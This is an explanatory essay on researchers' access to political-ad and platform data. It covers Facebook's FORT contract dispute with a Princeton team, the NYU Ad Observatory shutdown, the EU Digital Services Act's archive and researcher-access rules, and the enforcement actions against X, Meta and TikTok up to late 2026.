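Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommended that the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), or another agency, create one database of political ads on all platforms, with full targeting and delivery data. Platforms would also have to explain how their algorithms affect price and reach, say when and why they removed an ad, and keep its content available for review.

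The database would need a common definition of "political". In 2020, Google defined it by who the advertiser was, while Facebook also included ads about political issues. As a result, non-governmental organisations made up 23% of the advertisers in the Facebook data but only 8% in the Google data.

The team also wanted influencers to disclose their funding. In its blog post, it describes political influencers on TikTok as "often linked" with political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections. But it found direct links to PACs for only two of the 96 influencers it studied, and to political non-profits for six. Another 18 asked for donations. The better argument for disclosure is that outsiders could not see who was paying the rest.

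Finally, the team wanted each advertiser to have a single identifier on every platform, because matching advertisers by hand had taken a long time. Journalists still had to do similar work in 2026. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) combined Google's library with FEC records. One group, Think Big, ran an ad praising a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another, American Mission, promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Each group had received $20 million from Leading the Future, which opposes regulations that it believes constrain AI innovation.

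An identifier for each advertiser would have made Koltai's search easier but would not have revealed the connection, because Think Big and American Mission are separate organisations. To show that connection, the database would also have to include their funders.

The United States still had no such database at the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Tracker's *Midterms* is a public map of political advertising that combines data from Meta, Google and Snapchat. It has only partial data from Reddit and lists X as unavailable. Its Meta targeting data cover whole accounts, so users cannot see which ads used a particular targeting criterion in a particular place.

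Approved researchers can still get targeting data for individual ads, but Meta keeps the data for only seven years. The first records from the 2020 campaign will therefore expire in August 2027.

Finding the right ads is also difficult. *The direct democracy paradox* (2025), a study of Swiss political ads, notes that Meta's API requires a search by keyword or author, so researchers who want every ad on a topic have to guess which words those ads contain. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) notes that researchers also cannot automatically search Meta's or Google's library for digitally altered ads.

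The DSA requires ad archives in the EU, and Meta had been publishing both targeting and delivery data there. But Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU before a separate regulation on political advertising took effect on 10 October 2025. Google said in its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* that EU election ads from its old report would remain publicly accessible. But 404 Media reported in *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* that Google's library stopped showing any political ads from the EU that September, including those from past elections.

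## Who should decide what data auditors get?

In March 2021, the Princeton team applied for the targeting data that Facebook left out of its public library but released through FORT. Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues described the outcome that August in the blog post *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency*. Facebook told them that the contract they had to sign was "strictly non-negotiable" and that regulators had required it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

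Facebook had reason to be careful with outsiders, as Murgia, Criddle and Murphy explain in *Investigating Facebook* (2021). Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users through a third party without proper consent. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. But the Princeton team replied that nothing in the settlement required such a contract. Facebook later conceded by email that it was under no legal mandate and had its own business reasons.

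The team objected most to a clause that let Facebook read drafts before publication and identify "Confidential Information" for removal. Besides users' personal data, which few researchers would insist on publishing, the contract's definition covered Facebook's products, technology, data processing systems and policies, according to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*. The team was studying how Facebook priced and distributed political ads, so the definition might have covered its main findings. The team asked whether information about how campaigns had targeted ads in 2020 was confidential, and Facebook did not explain its position. The team also asked which data it would get and which tools it could use, and by August it had been waiting since May for an answer.

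The team withdrew because it did not want to spend months on research it might be unable to publish. Facebook told Digiday that it didn't restrict researchers' questions or conclusions. It said that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed the agreement and that it had not rejected any papers.

That record is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't resolve the team's objection. Facebook could have a passage removed without rejecting the paper, and a count of rejected papers leaves out studies that researchers decided not to start. The team also discovered that another project had negotiated its way out of the review clause, so the terms were not really fixed. That December the company, now called Meta, launched a new research tool for about two dozen invited institutions. The tool did not require the contract, but Meta still insisted on reviewing work that involved sensitive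 user data.

### The Ad Observatory and the case for a law

The Princeton team went public because Facebook had used the FTC argument again. Researchers at New York University (NYU) ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed them. On 3 August 2021, Facebook announced that it had disabled the researchers' accounts. It accused them of unauthorised scraping, cited its privacy obligations under the FTC settlement and suggested that they use FORT instead. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, had told Digiday in May that FORT's targeting data was too limited to interest them.

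The volunteers had agreed to share what they saw. In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My Dog*, a podcast episode from that month, Papakyriakopoulos told the journalist Bob Garfield that the "users" who had not given permission were the advertisers. The FTC also rejected Facebook's explanation. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

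In the same interview, Papakyriakopoulos called for regulations that define what data researchers should get from platforms and how. He wanted the rules to cover every platform, because Google and others were also very opaque. He thought companies follow the idea of "the less we provide, the safer we are", since disclosure might lead to restrictions on their business. He added that better data might also reveal positive effects of social media.

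Meta's most generous collaboration of the period supports his argument. For a set of studies of the 2020 election, Meta gave 17 outside academics the right to publish without its review and accepted an independent observer. But it still controlled the data and sometimes extracted it for the academics. The observer concluded that regulation was indispensable. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) cite a later analysis that one of them co-wrote. It found that research from a Meta collaboration around that election made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because the research did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm.

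### What the DSA requires

In 2021 the DSA was still a proposal. Its strictest rules now apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission, which supervises them, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026, Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. Three provisions matter most to external auditors.

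Article 39 requires each of these companies to keep a library of all the ads it shows, political or not. Each entry includes the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform's website or app. Researchers don't need to work at a university to use it, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use only what they need. Daphne Keller explains in Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) that they can collect the data through an API, a dashboard or scraping. Article 40(12) doesn't mention scraping by name, but the Commission has twice treated it as a required form of access. Researchers can also use scraping to check the data they get from an API or dashboard. Those who scraped TikTok discovered that its research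 API left out the company's own videos and Taylor Swift's.

Article 40(4) covers internal data. An academic applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which vets the researcher and the project. If the platform thinks a request would expose trade secrets, it can ask the coordinator to amend the request, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. A delegated act, a supplementary law that the Commission adopted in July 2025, sets out the detailed procedure. It came into force on 29 October, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*.

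Under the FORT contract, Facebook would have read the draft and then decided what was confidential, whereas under Article 40(4) a regulator decides before the research begins. Vetted researchers must also commit to publishing their results.

Papakyriakopoulos argued in 2021 for legislation in general, and his team addressed its 2022 recommendations to US regulators. The table below is therefore a comparison with the DSA's text, not his own assessment of the law.

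| What the team asked for | What the DSA provides |
|---|---|
| One database for all platforms | A separate archive for each very large platform |
| A common definition of "political" | None, but the archives cover all ads |
| Full targeting data | The main criteria for including or excluding groups |
| Full delivery data | Total people reached, with figures by country for targeted groups |
| What each ad cost | Not required |
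| How algorithms affect price and reach | Platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators, not to the public |
| Reasons for removing an ad | Required |
| Removed ads kept available for review | The archive must leave out the ad and its sponsor |
| One identifier per advertiser | The advertiser's name only |
| Influencers' funding | Posts that influencers declare to be commercial |

Article 39 would require the archive entry for the night school's ad to show that the school targeted all adults and reached 900 people, but not that 600 of them were men. Meta's EU archive goes beyond this legal minimum by including age and gender.

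The law's treatment of removed ads is almost the opposite of what the team wanted. There is a case for the rule, because an archive that kept illegal ads would continue to publish them. But the public can read a platform's reason for removing an ad and can't check it against the ad itself. A vetted researcher could still request the removed ads under Article 40(4).

The separate EU regulation on political advertising requires disclosure of what sponsors paid, which would have filled another gap. Google and Meta instead stopped selling political ads in the EU, as they had in Washington State, so the stricter rules left auditors with less to study. Article 39 did little to preserve older ads, because it requires platforms to keep an entry for only one year after the ad last runs. Most of the election ads that disappeared from Google's library in September 2025 were older than that.

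### How access works in 2026

Public data should be easy for auditors to get, since users can already see it. Bekavac and Mayer checked how much of it the research APIs provide. They ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok around the 2025 German election, and recorded over 4,000 recommended posts in more than 200 hours. The APIs returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

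The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study, researchers had full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Meta reduced the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Those minimums would have excluded 11% and 2.5% of the same posts. This is a large improvement, though Meta chose all three thresholds.

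The posts missing from TikTok's API may be missing because most of them had probably disappeared from TikTok too. When the researchers checked the platform itself in March 2025, only 77% of the posts were still online. But political posts disappeared more often, with 54% still online compared with 79% of the others. An auditor studying moderation would particularly want to see the posts that had disappeared.

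The APIs also leave out information about the posts they do include. For one Instagram post, the researchers counted 236 data fields sent to the user's browser and 100 available through Meta's API. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record content warnings, fact-checks and reduced distribution. The comparison covers only one post, and Meta doesn't document what these fields mean, but fields like these would help an auditor separate the platform's decisions from users' behaviour.

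Meta also limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week. One post in the sample had about 3.2 million, so collecting them all would take more than six weeks. Researchers usually have to analyse the data in an environment that the platform controls or approves, and have their results reviewed before they can export them. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a 2024 Commission report that some platforms required researchers to submit drafts before publication. Papakyriakopoulos's team refused the same condition in 2021.

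The DSA allows much of this because it doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible" data. Papakyriakopoulos wanted the law to specify what data platforms provide and how, but platforms have largely set their own rules on both. Bekavac and Mayer propose amending the DSA to cover every post that a platform recommends beyond the poster's own network, along with the data sent to users' devices. They would also explicitly permit scraping and ban technical limits that make an approved project unworkable.

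Access to internal data started later. Pierri and colleagues had taken part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national coordinators. They expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and thought the first requests would move slowly, partly because researchers care about method and openness while regulators worry about legal liability.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its ad archive, its obstruction of researchers and its misleading blue checkmarks. EU Reporter records this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. X then proposed to make its archive easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from scraping it.

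A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The European Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026, after clarifying several points that X had to consider, according to its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to make the changes, and an external auditor will then assess them. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is also trying to overturn the fine, with support from the US government.

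TikTok avoided a fine over its ad archive by making binding commitments. The commitments include showing each ad in full, with its links, and updating the archive faster, as described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access public data and had left them with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta settled another part of that case on 30 November 2026. Its commitments concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, not researchers' access to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

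The Commission's latest preliminary findings are about harm to users. In November 2026 it objected to TikTok's recommendation algorithm (McKay, 2026, *European Union Regulators Tell TikTok to Plug 'Rabbit Holes' or Else*). On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. Its evidence against Meta included publicly available material from outside the company (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Outside research can therefore help a regulator even when the case isn't about access.

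### Reasons to withhold data

Privacy is the most serious objection. Emma Briant, who studies Cambridge Analytica, told Murgia and colleagues that not everyone seeking Facebook's data would have a strict ethics process and secure systems. The DSA's vetting reasonably addresses that concern for internal data. But Rebekah Tromble, a political communication researcher, says companies have also used privacy law as an excuse. When Facebook cited the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as a reason to refuse data on individual users, she asked policymakers in Brussels and learned that the law had an exception for academic research. Meta said it was unclear whether the exception applied to the company.

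Deleted posts are a harder case, because Bekavac and Mayer want researchers to have access to them, while TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer in the API. A user who deletes a post they regret has a good claim to be left alone, but a platform that removes a post under its own rules has a much weaker claim to keep it from an auditor. The APIs don't show why a post disappeared, though doing so would let researchers treat the two cases differently.

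Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Amazon won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order on the Commission's appeal. Pierri and colleagues add that platforms are restricting data to stop rival AI companies from training on it. This may justify limits on bulk copying, but it's a poor reason to refuse researchers who are independent of commercial interests. An ad's price isn't much of a secret either, since the advertiser already knows it and US television stations have to disclose their ad prices. Campaigns may reasonably worry about rivals copying their targeting, but platforms could publish the targeting data after the election.

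Cost can be as much of an obstacle for researchers as a refusal. SCL reported that X's academic API cost up to $5,000 a month. Free access would remove that charge, but researchers would still have to pay for lawyers and secure computing. Pierri and colleagues describe a circular problem in which researchers need data to win a grant and a grant to get the data. They found no dedicated funding to solve it.

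Finally, Article 40 protects only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or public health. An audit of political ads in a German election should qualify, but the Princeton team's study of the 2020 US election probably would not. Some platforms have also rejected applications by interpreting "systemic risks" narrowly.

A limit makes sense for internal data because answering each request takes work and can expose sensitive information. It is harder to defend for posts that anyone can see. In her Verfassungsblog article, Keller imagines a linguist tracing a slang word from 4chan and Reddit to Instagram and then to news sites. When she wrote, Article 40(12) could have covered only the Instagram data, and only if the project concerned a listed risk, such as discrimination against disabled people. The linguist might get funding more easily by studying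 Instagram alone, but then couldn't see how the word spread.
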